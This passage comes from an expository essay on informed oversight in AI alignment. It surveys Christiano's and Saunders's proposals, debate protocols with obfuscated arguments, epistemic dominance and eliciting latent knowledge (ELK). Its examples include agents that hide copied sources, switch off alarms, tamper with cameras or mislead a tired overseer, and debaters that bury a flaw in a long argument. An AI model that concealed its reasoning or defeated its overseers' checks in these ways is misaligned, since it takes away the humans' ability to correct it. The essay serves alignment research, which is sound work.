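One remedy is for B to look at how A arrived at y, which works if A keeps a record that she can follow. In Christiano's painting example, the agent might look up other pictures in an external memory, and B could check which ones it looked at. But if A has absorbed the features of a picture into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, there is no such record. Arbital adds that the remedy requires B to understand something about how A's mind is built. The water engineers could print every number inside their agent, and P would be somewhere in the printout, but they would not recognise it.

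B could instead train a second agent to study A's computation and explain it to her. In the oracle model, the explainer would have to find z. If z is still visible in A's working, B could probably have found it herself. If A has discarded or scrambled z, the explainer faces the same search that B could not complete. Cheating was easy for A because it started from z, so an explainer as capable as A may be unable to recover what A knew. To reward the explainer, B would also have to judge whether its explanations leave anything out, which is the original problem.

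A itself would make a better explainer, since it already has the information. Christiano considered paying it to explain. A produces an explanation along with y and receives

score + λ × informativeness,

where informativeness measures how much the explanation tells B about y, and λ is a number that sets how much this counts. The trouble is that the most informative thing A can do after copying an essay is to name the book, and this lowers its score. The figures below are made up to show the effect.

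| What A does | Score | Informativeness | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Copies and hides the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies and names the source | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A copies and hides the source when λ is small, and copies in order to confess when λ is large. With these figures, no value of λ leads A to write an original essay, because doing so beats copying and hiding the source only if λ is above 4, and beats copying and naming the source only if λ is below about 0.67.

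Saunders suggested a way round this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. B scores y before she reads its explanation, using what she has learned from all of A's past explanations, and rewards the new explanation only for information she didn't already have. The first time A copies and names its source, it receives both rewards in full. After that, B recognises the copying and gives it a low score, and the explanation gets no reward because she has heard it before. Each essay is a separate training episode, so A gains nothing by holding back in one to do better in the next. In the table, the best A can get is now the 0.6 for the original essay.

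For this to work, A's explanations must help B with more than the case in hand. Naming one copied book protects B against copying from that book but not from the 999,999 others, whereas explaining how A chooses passages to copy might protect her against copying in general. Saunders points out that A may learn to carry out a trick long before it learns to explain it, and that B cannot notice the trick in the meantime. He also says that the scheme does not help with deceptive actions that nobody can explain in a general way. To explain P, the water agent would have to teach its overseer to recognise P in new readings, rather than just tell her that P stood at 0.83 on Tuesday.

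### Approving only what the overseer understands

In the comments under *Thoughts on reward engineering*, another of Christiano's essays, Wei Dai asked why B needed any of this. He and Christiano discussed an agent that defends a computer network. B can watch every bit that crosses an interface and still learn almost nothing, because traffic that looks innocuous can do great damage. If B gives a high reward whenever she thinks nobody attacked, A will search for actions that make her think so, such as disabling whatever would have shown her the attack.

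Dai proposed that B give a low rating to any action whose rationale she cannot understand. This would limit A to B's level, but amplification could raise that level later. A could also attach an explanation to each action as a hint.

Christiano replied that a good deal of useful knowledge would then go unused. Suppose experience shows that an action X works, but finding out why is very hard. The overseer would never approve it. Amplification might enable her to understand X only when the agent had become much more capable, and by then the agent would have found a more sophisticated action Y that she did not understand. In an interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large part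 of what the AI could do for them. Refusing is even harder when competitors are approving such designs.

Dai asked whether B could approve X on its record if she can see that it works. Christiano answered that if B accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" as an argument, A may again know something that B doesn't, such as why an action that looked good wasn't. B would also see a long run without detected attacks if A had switched off the alarms.

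He also objected that it is unclear what it would mean to approve only understood actions. Any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that she doesn't, and she cannot rule out the ones she hasn't thought of. When the water agent opens a valve, she understands that the pressure downstream will rise, but opening the valve also changes P. If the rule requires her to understand every consequence of an action, it forbids opening valves, and if it requires only that the action make sense to her, it allows the change to P.

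Dai's proposal also requires B to notice when she has not understood, and people seem to be bad at this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants tested the code and looked over its results, but none of their checks gave them the evidence they needed to find a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A suitable test would have revealed the fault, so these people lacked evidence rather than a concept. Someone who lacks the concept is presumably worse off, because she would not know what to test for.

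Christiano saw two difficulties with hints. First, B sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent that wants her approval has no reason to supply one. A second agent might supply it, as in debate, where two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, but he considered it an open question whether debate works. The second difficulty matters more for unreadable concepts. An agent can know something because of complicated regularities in its training data, and hints are not enough to show these to the overseer. The plagiarism example and the oracle model are misleading here because each has a short hint that would tell B everything she needs (a title in the first, z in the second), while there may be no short hint for P.

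Dai suggested giving B access to A's training data. Christiano agreed that this is a reason to think informed oversight isn't obviously impossible. But training has repeatedly adjusted A's parameters to fit the data, and he saw no guarantee that a procedure B could follow step by step would extract everything A had learned.

Dai also asked why any of this was worse than having B make the decisions herself, since her own decisions would also sometimes have bad consequences she had not foreseen. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work. The exceptions are people who get lucky or who run a very powerful search for something that works, and he found such searches frightening for the same reason. Dai was not fully convinced, because someone protecting her own network might try several defences and keep the one after which her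 detector reported no attacks, when that defence might have caused the detector to miss attacks. Dai seems to be right, and her example helps show that the danger comes from choosing among many options by how good they look, which training does far more than any person could.

A could instead be trained to imitate what B would do, so that nobody has to score its outputs. Christiano accepted that B would not then need informed oversight to set the right target. She would still need it to check that the trained system had not developed sophisticated reasoning of its own that led it away from that target. Christiano also did not see how imitation could compete with training on a score, unless scores turned out to add nothing.

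### Penalties for faults that rarely come to light

B may not have to catch every fault. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes that she find a check that at least occasionally exposes a forbidden action, and make the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

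Suppose that A gains g if B does not detect a forbidden action, that she detects it with probability d, and that the penalty is F. On average the action is worth

(1 − d)g − dF,

which is negative only if F is greater than g(1 − d)/d. If the gain is 1 and B detects one case in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 99. In the library, where B looks at a hundred books out of a million, d is one in ten thousand and the penalty must exceed 9,999. B never has to find the particular book that A copied, as long as A knows she might.

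In the oracle model, B can guess a z at random and check whether O(zxx) equals y. Her chance of guessing right is about one in 10³⁰, so she needs a penalty of about 10³⁰ to make cheating lower A's expected reward. But she would never guess right during training, so A could not learn about the penalty from experience and would have to work it out from the rules. Saunders assumes that A models the rewards correctly, but that is a strong assumption for a system that learns by trial and error.

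Penalties this large have side effects when A is unsure what B forbids. In Saunders's example, A can write about Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. A might accidentally plagiarise one of the many people who have written about Shakespeare, so it chooses the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. A also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, which makes B's checks less effective. Saunders would rather have A weigh an action's usefulness against the probability that it is forbidden. B could arrange this if she knew d. She usually doesn't, but he argues that a low estimate of d would still deter A from anything it knew was forbidden and would reduce its excess caution.

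He also applies the idea to shutdown. The overseer switches the agent off at a random moment, examines its memory and penalizes it heavily if it was planning to disconnect the off button or trying to hide information. This works only if the agent starts out safe and transparent and the overseer can detect any attempt to become unsafe or opaque.

A penalty can deter the agent only if d is above zero. If a concept leaves no trace that B can read, d is zero and the forbidden action is worth g on average, however large the penalty. The water overseer could inspect her agent at random every day for years and find nothing wrong, because a high P would look to her like any other set of pressure readings.

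For the general case, Saunders suggests that B could draw her hints at random from all strings up to some maximum length. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, but the set would contain every explanation that anyone could write at that length. If one of them would teach the overseer about P, then d is tiny but not zero, and some penalty is large enough. If none would, the method fails. (He notes that the set might also contain strings that would convince B that every safe action is forbidden.)

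A penalty also deters A only from actions that A knows B would forbid. If the water agent believes a high P is harmless, it has no reason to expect a penalty and will let P rise. So the method targets agents that hide faults on purpose, and Christiano already thought developers were more likely to prevent deliberate concealment than honest mistakes.

### Feedback that strengthens a fault

An overseer who doesn't know what the agent knows can do everything right and still let harm through. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through a case in which a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item off a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will shift. The operator on the floor cannot read the sensors, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. To her a safe retrieval is worth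 430 on average and a hazardous one −840, so going ahead looks worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

The overseer would step in only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34 per cent. The robot doesn't ask her because asking would cause a delay with a penalty of 100, and it expects her to tell it to go ahead anyway. The stack topples into the aisle seven times in ten.

In this model, the operator is careful and has the same goal as the robot. Tong shows that the problem disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, because she then knows to stop when it asks. She also learns from what happens. A sound rack never topples, so she would know from one toppled stack that the hazard is real. Even a normal pick followed by later instability is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a good one. Seeing this would raise her estimate that the bracket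 is bad from 30 to 46 per cent, and she would step in the next time.

Harms and Christiano both hope overseer correction will work this way, which requires the harm to show up in something the overseer can see. Tong defines the overseer's payoff over the outcomes she observes, so the model cannot represent a harm she never sees. If the mains last ten years whatever P does, ten years of observations will leave the water overseer exactly as confident as she was at the start. An agreed signal might serve her better. The agent could ask whenever it expected she would object if she understood, and she could tell it to stop without learning what P is. But her correction would then depend on the agent's prediction of her wishes, as self-correction does, and a refusal would not teach the agent anything it had not already guessed.

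The problem is worse if the agent is trying to get a high score, as A is in Christiano's set-up. Suppose one pumping schedule saves £5 and leaves P alone, while another saves £8 but raises P and does £20 of damage that nobody will trace to the schedule. Their true values are 5 and −12, but the overseer scores them at 5 and 8. Each time she compares the two, she trains the agent to prefer the one that raises P. In the toy model, she only failed to remove the faults she couldn't see, but here her feedback adds to them. So b rises with every round of training, which moves the agent toward the rim of the basin instead of the bottom.

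Feedback may get worse even on the faults an overseer can see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible loop in today's systems, many of which train on human approval. An alert overseer might examine a plan and withhold approval, whereas a tired one accepts any fluent rationale. Retraining on her approvals then favours whatever gets past a tired overseer. An agent that can predict what she won't inspect could also choose plans, explanations or timing that keep her from noticing a problem. The paper argues for this loop but does not measure it. In the toy model, the loop would lower k, the share of readable error that the overseer fixes each round. If k fell from 0.5 to 0.1, readable error would settle at 10 instead of 2.

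To give feedback that reliably improves the agent, B must know everything A knows about how good y is, even if she could not have thought of y herself. Christiano later described this relation as epistemic dominance, which means that B's beliefs already account for everything useful in A's. He does not expect an unaided person to achieve this, but he hopes that a person helped by many copies of the current agent can achieve it relative to the agent they are training.

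## Whether a stronger overseer could learn any concept the agent uses

The overseer in the water example had no help. With enough copies of the current agent assisting her, as in iterated amplification, she might find out what P is and why it matters. This defence of overseer correction succeeds only if a large enough team can understand everything the agent understands. Christiano treats that as an open question, because some kinds of reasoning might work even though no group of people could understand them.

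### What the team would have to know

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to define ascription universality, the property the team needs. Roughly, the team has to be better informed than any program it might face. Programs can be arbitrarily sophisticated, so no fixed team could do this. Christiano therefore lets the team grow with the program, and hopes it needs to be only slightly more powerful than the program.

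To compare the team with the program, Christiano first has to say what each believes. He asks the team. The program might not answer questions, so he infers its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it believes a certain line is lost for White. If a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 if the number had been composite, one can say that it knows the number is prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make this second method precise, since it depends on what would have happened if arithmetic had been different. The team has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would attribute to the program.

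Stuart Armstrong had argued that nobody can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and he objected that beliefs raise the same problem. A player with true beliefs and an irrational player with false ones could make the same move. Anyone interpreting the program must decide how irrational it is, so in Armstrong's view they prescribe its beliefs rather than discover them.

Christiano partly addresses this in a reply to another reader. The team has to match the program's beliefs under every reasonable reading, since he doesn't assume that a program has one true set of beliefs. Including silly readings doesn't make this harder, because a program is hard to match only where it has done real work to make its beliefs accurate. But this leaves open which readings are reasonable. A method that looked up the truth and attributed it to the program would imply that even a pocket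 calculator knows everything. Christiano would exclude such a method because the method itself does the hard work, and he admits that this is the least formal part of his definition.

### The dominance condition

Being better informed can't mean having a more accurate estimate of every quantity. No team could achieve that, because learning a true fact can make an estimate worse. An engineer who learns that a water main is eighty years old rightly becomes more confident that it will burst this year, and if it doesn't burst, her new estimate is less accurate than her old one.

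Christiano therefore defines "better informed" from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E[X] be the value the observer expects some quantity X to have, and let E₁ and E₂ be the corresponding expectations of the team and the program. The team dominates the program if

E[X | F(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | F(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact F about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is what the observer expects X to be once she has learned F. The right side is what she then expects the team's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, she goes by the team's estimate whatever else she learns about the team or the program.

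Suppose X is the number of mains that will burst next year. The team predicts 3 and the program predicts 12. If the team dominates the program, an observer who hears both predictions will expect 3. If the program's prediction would raise her estimate to 7, she thinks it reflects something the team missed.

This condition would be too easy to satisfy if an observer could ignore any program they didn't understand. Christiano's counterexample is a program found by searching for whatever predicts well. An observer has good reason to trust such a program on its record, without knowing how it works, so the team can't ignore it either.

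The condition depends on who is observing. If Christiano is the observer, a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. The condition guarantees only that the observer has no reason to expect the program to outwit the team. If the program proposes a computer with a hidden backdoor that would work, the observer expects the team to know about it, but she could be wrong. This is a difficulty when concepts are unreadable, because the observer is also a person and may trust the team because she can't see what it lacks. Christiano hopes that a better definition, based on what a reasoner is justified in believing, would remove the dependence on an observer, though he notes that philosophers have long worked on justified belief without producing what he needs.

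### Three programs to understand

Christiano tried the idea on increasingly strange programs. In each case, a search has found a program that correctly answers a set of past questions, and people now use it to answer new ones. He asks whether HCH could learn what the program knows. HCH is an idealised form of amplification in which a person answers questions with help from copies of herself, who can consult further copies.

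The first program makes deductions from axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The team can follow each deduction and check how well the axioms explain the past answers. Suppose Bob's eyes twitch in nine bluffs out of ten if the axiom about them is true, and in half of his bluffs if it is false. A team that initially gave this axiom a 1 per cent chance of being true would give it a 78 per cent chance after seeing his eyes twitch in ten bluffs in a row. Once the team accepts the axioms, it can repeat the program's deductions and reach all its conclusions. The program's statements are already in the team's language, so they need no translation.

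The second program simulates physics. Suppose it models a room atom by atom, and Alice is in the room. The simulation determines whether Alice is about to leave, so by some reasonable reading the program has a belief about her, but it represents only atoms. The team can confirm that the physics is accurate and still not know where Alice is. It needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a claim that relates low-level facts to high-level ones, such as that this cluster of atoms is Alice's hand. A good bridging hypothesis should explain both the facts the team already knows about Alice and why the atoms obey constraints the team would expect of people, such as never passing through walls.

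Christiano hopes, but does not prove, that finding the bridge is not much harder than finding the physics was. The search selected this physics because it explained what people had observed about the room, so it must already contain part of the bridge.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a smaller problem of this kind. Imagined scientists have two sensors in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules, and notice that a certain pair of signals, one at each sensor, occurs surprisingly often. The cause is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. The scientists' model reproduces the signals by simulating a large random grid for 1,000 steps, but no part of the model is labeled "glider". The paper proposes searching for an argument that explains why the model produces so many of these pairs, and gliders should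 appear in that argument. The scientists can start this search because they have already noticed the frequent pairs, but the water overseer has seen nothing odd for P to explain.

The third program reasons in a way no person does. It forecasts whether the stock market will rise, using a table of numbers in which each row and column stands for a statement about the world. The entry in row i and column j is meant to be the probability that statements i and j are both true. Statement 0 is that the market will rise, so entry (0, 0) is the forecast. The table must follow rules that hold for any such probabilities. For example, if i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j cannot be larger than the entry for i and k. The table must also be positive semi-definite, which ensures that the average of a squared quantity is never negative. Among the tables that follow these rules, the program picks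 the one with the largest log determinant, the logarithm of a single number computed from all the entries.

A small made-up example shows why this might work. Suppose the only other uncertain statement is that the central bank will cut rates, and that a cut implies a market rise. Add a row for something already known to be true. If a is the probability of a rise and b the probability of a cut, the determinant is b(a − b)(1 − a), which is largest when a is 2/3 and b is 1/3. This forecast is sensible because the market rises in two of the three possible combinations (a cut and a rise, a rise alone, or neither).

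But anyone who opened the program would find a grid of numbers and an instruction to maximise a determinant, with no label showing which row means a rate cut. A bridging hypothesis has to include the meaning of each row and a reason to trust the numbers. Christiano doesn't think the team can rely on a theoretical argument that the method is sound. Such an argument may be much harder to find than the program was, and a version people can follow may be much longer than the program. He also expects that some good methods have no such argument.

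The team would therefore have to learn from the program's record. Christiano compares two explanations of the program's success. The first is that the method produces a table that happens to predict well when read a certain way. The second is that the world itself tends to be described by tables with large determinants, when read that way. The second explains both why the program's rules match what people know about probability and why its forecasts come true, so Christiano hopes a careful reasoner would find it simpler and come to believe the rest of the table too. He calls this "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal account of such reasoning that even applies to the case.

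In the second and third cases, the evidence for a bridge comes from things people already know. The team can identify the row for rate cuts because it knows how rate cuts relate to other events. If row 57 stood for something like P, the team would have to invent the concept using only the row's relations to other rows. That might be enough, as it sometimes is when scientists name an unseen cause, but Christiano's examples don't test whether it is.

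Christiano is more hopeful about agents that design other agents. If program f designs program g by reasoning, a team that understands f also understands why f expects g to work, and can use that to begin understanding g. He is "much more worried" about opaque methods that simply turn out to work. In iterated amplification, an agent may help train its successor, but the training is still a search for whatever gets good results, so the case that worries him can arise in every round.

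### Knowing what a program knows without taking it apart

Alex Zhu illustrated the worry in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down nearly 3,900 results. Many came to him in flashes he could not explain, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. Zhu accepted that a team reasoning in explicit steps could verify such results, but saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, and he took universality to require this.

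Wei Dai guessed that the team would have to reverse-engineer a program that reasoned like Ramanujan, work out why its methods succeed and then reason the same way. Dai doubted that a slightly larger team could do this, because it might require new theory, and the amount of work might grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the program. Dai pointed out that an overseer who understood everything in a model while training it would in effect be programming it by hand, through small nudges. If so, her agents would probably fall behind those of developers who didn't insist on understanding their models.

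Christiano replied that the team needs to understand only the facts the model has learned, not everything it does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It probably learns no facts its user doesn't know, yet running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand. The team can also use an intuition because it works. If Ramanujan's guesses have always turned out true when checked, the team can infer that his next guess is probably true without knowing how he made it.

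Dai pointed out that the record would look the same whether the process always outputs true statements or only does so where someone can check. Dai thought the second possibility might remain almost 50 per cent likely, which would be unsafe for a scheme that relies on such judgments many times. Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from, and said that being wrong would be catastrophic only if the process was working to push the system off course. He agreed that a process could tell the truth to earn trust and exploit it later, and that the team would then have to know what was going on inside it.

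The regression example shows that the team can skip some of the reverse-engineering, but not how much. A fitted line has no hidden facts to miss, but the water agent has learned that P matters, which the overseer needs to know. She would not learn this from the agent's record, since every forecast she can check might be right.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate between two AI systems is another way to help an overseer. Researchers hoped that each debater would point the human judge to the weak step in the other's argument, so that she could evaluate a huge argument by checking a small part of it.

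Barnes and Christiano tested this in *Debate update* (2020), with people as debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, and the judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The experimenters found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but not what they named obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew contained a mistake, but neither could find it.

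Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes chosen so that factoring it would be infeasible. The honest debater proves that the number has prime factors by running a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because knowing that would bring her much closer to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to spot this particular trick, but they found no such giveaway in the physics arguments.

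A dishonest debater can hide a mistake by supporting the false answer with a claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then supporting that claim in the same way, and so on, until the mistake is in one step out of very many. If there are 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. An honest argument can be just as long, and a single mistake could invalidate it too, so the judge cannot reject arguments just because they are long.

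Barnes and Christiano trace the problem partly to concepts. An expert's concepts let her give a short argument, but a layperson who lacks them needs a much longer one, which may have nothing to do with how the expert reached her answer. The expert may trust a concept because of long experience but be unable to derive it from anything simpler, in which case her expertise gives her little help in finding a mistake in the longer argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that even when a computation is short enough for an AI to judge, the version that a human can judge may be too long to produce.

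Amplification has the same problem, because the agent may be unable to answer one of the subquestions. The overseer could not always tell whether a breakdown was sound without working through the whole tree of subquestions. If the water agent tried to explain P through simple claims about valves and pumps, the overseer might have thousands of claims to check, and neither she nor her assistants would know where to look for a mistake.

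### What newer debate protocols prove

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) avoids obfuscated arguments, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets them leave most of it unwritten. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if it is right, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate.

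The estimator never has to find the mistake. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator says exactly one is false and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover hides the mistake in the same way again, the next error is about 0.01, so the prover gains little by obfuscating.

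This requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100.

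Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can count on a certain payoff if the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim. They also proved that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff down, with an amount of computation that is a bounded multiple of the prover's. The bound grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step, so q has to stay small. This second result doesn't require stability, so the protocol may reject a true argument for being delicate, but on average it won't reward a false one. (The first version defined stability wrongly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the 2026 revision.)

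Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but said the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions into parts. The honest prover still needs a stable argument made of questions it can answer, and nobody has shown that important decisions usually have one.

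*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems. The challenger either wins by showing that an argument is too sensitive, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities computed from the argument's structure. A prover who starts from a false claim is caught with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch the prover 99 per cent of the time. By comparison, if each claim rested on 99 papers, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. Each side now does best by being honest, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average.

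Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that can be questioned but not inspected. Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and has a single AI prove its answer interactively. According to Li and colleagues, someone must write down the whole computation in advance for this to work, and either the computation must tolerate a small share of wrong answers or the judgments must have a special algebraic structure.

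The judge's time need not be the obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge can settle a computation of a million logical steps by reading about 23 bits of a debate. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find a mistake.

All these proofs assume that the argument ends in questions a human can answer correctly. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, for example, the truth of each final subclaim is by definition whatever the human judge would say. So the theorems show how to find a mistake in an argument once the argument is in the judge's concepts, but leave that translation to the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

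Wrong verdicts may do more damage than one would expect. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from verdicts what the judge will accept. For any constant d above 1, the paper constructs a problem that a learner can master with d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. With d at 10, fifty wrong verdicts could cause hundreds of mistakes. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, the error rate settles near the share of bad labels.

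Lechner and colleagues also think that an AI's advantage over its judge more probably comes from facts about the world that it has learned and people haven't than from the greater computing power that debate theory mostly assumes. The water agent, which found P in thousands of pressure readings, fits this description. In a debate, the overseer could be shown any one of those readings and judge it correctly without seeing that it belongs to a pattern.

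## How translation into human concepts can mislead

An overseer who cannot learn the agent's concepts could ask the agent to answer in her own. The water overseer doesn't need to understand P if the agent can tell her that the mains will burst in ten years. To do this, the agent must have learned to translate, but it could have learned to tell her only what she would have concluded anyway.

### The intended map and the indirect one

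In 2021 Christiano used two models of the world to describe the problem. The human's model, W, has a set S of possible histories (sequences of events, described in her concepts), a probability for each, and a rule O for what the cameras and other instruments would record in each. The agent's model, W′, has its own histories S′, probabilities and rule O′. Both models make predictions about the same recordings, so they can make the same prediction for every pixel of a video and still describe what caused it in quite different terms.

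Suppose someone asks the agent how many trees are in a garden, but the agent's own classification of plants has no category for trees. To answer, it needs a map from histories in its own model, W′, to histories in the person's model. Christiano calls this map c. The agent is meant to work out in W′ what is probably happening, translate the result with c, and read off the answer.

The agent could instead use an indirect map, c*. It takes one of its own histories, works out what the camera would show, and then works out what a person who saw that would believe. In symbols,

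c*(s′) = Pr(s | O(s) = O′(s′)),

where the right-hand side is the probability she would give to each of her histories s after seeing the recording that s′ produces. Answers through c* are in her concepts, but they leave out everything the agent knows that doesn't change what she would conclude from the recording.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a camera shows a cat in a room. Before looking, the overseer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has hacked the camera to show a recorded cat in an empty room. Otherwise she thinks a cat is as likely to be there as not. Seeing the cat raises her estimate of a hack to

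0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002,

so she is 99.8 per cent sure that the cat is real. The agent sees the same video, but it notices a regularity in the pixels for which she has no concept, and this makes it 99 per cent sure of a hack.

| Question | Answer through c | Answer through c* |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat in the room? | 1% likely | 99.8% likely |
| Has someone hacked the camera? | 99% likely | 0.2% likely |

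The agent would give the same answers through c* whether it was 99.99 per cent sure of the hack or sure there was no hack. A real cat and a skilled hack look alike to the overseer, so c* translates both into the same beliefs.

Training the agent on questions that people can answer reliably doesn't favour c over c*. Suppose developers collect 10,000 videos. In most of them the camera works, and in some the hack is so crude that a stopped clock on the wall reveals it. Both maps give the right answer every time. If the collection also includes ten skilled hacks, the overseer will label them as real cats. An agent that uses c will then disagree with ten labels, while one that uses c* will match them all. More careful labelling would remove this advantage for c* but wouldn't give c one.

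Training might also favour c* because it is simpler. It requires only the two models of the world, whereas c also requires a correspondence between them, which could be very complicated. Christiano was not confident of this argument, and he looked for properties that would reveal c*, such as continuity. If a hacker's work gets slightly worse, the translation through c changes slightly, from a perfect hack to an imperfect one. The translation through c* jumps from a real cat to a hacked camera as soon as the flaw becomes visible. But to test for such jumps, developers would need to say which of the agent's histories are close together, and Christiano found no good way to do that without relying on c*.

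### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the choice between these maps into a research problem, usually known as ELK. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI looks for actions that lead to videos people would rate highly.

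Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might trap a robber, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos look equally good. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the second video without representing the picture somewhere in its computation, so in some sense it has information about the tampering.

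The developers therefore attach a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal computation as input and outputs answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that uses c a direct translator and one that uses c* a human simulator.

To make the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator precise, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the human and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of linked variables with probabilities attached. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator searches those points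 for the diamond and fills in the human's variable accordingly. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out how a person would fill in their variables after seeing them.

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which that method could produce a reporter that gives plainly false answers when the predictor knows better. One such case, even an unlikely one, defeats the proposal, because they want a method that works however training shapes the predictor. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but don't show that it usually will.

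### Proposed repairs and their counterexamples

One proposal is to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the video herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a person who has checked for all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

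The builder could respond by having AI assistants teach the operator more physics. This works if people can learn whatever the predictor learns with comparable effort, and they may not be able to. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training, does not require anyone to understand its steps. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might need far more computation to train, which would put developers who insisted on understanding at the disadvantage that Dai described.

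As a last resort, people could adopt the best predictive model as their own. But it might contain no variable for the diamond or the robber, so they would have an excellent model of the world and still be unable to find the diamond in it. This is ontology identification, the problem that arose earlier for an agent told to make diamond, and it is the hard case for ELK because better labels no longer help. Christiano and colleagues worry most that some of a network's reasoning will use a mass of correlations that nobody would recognise as concepts. They worry less about a mismatch between atoms and solid objects, which people could probably work out.

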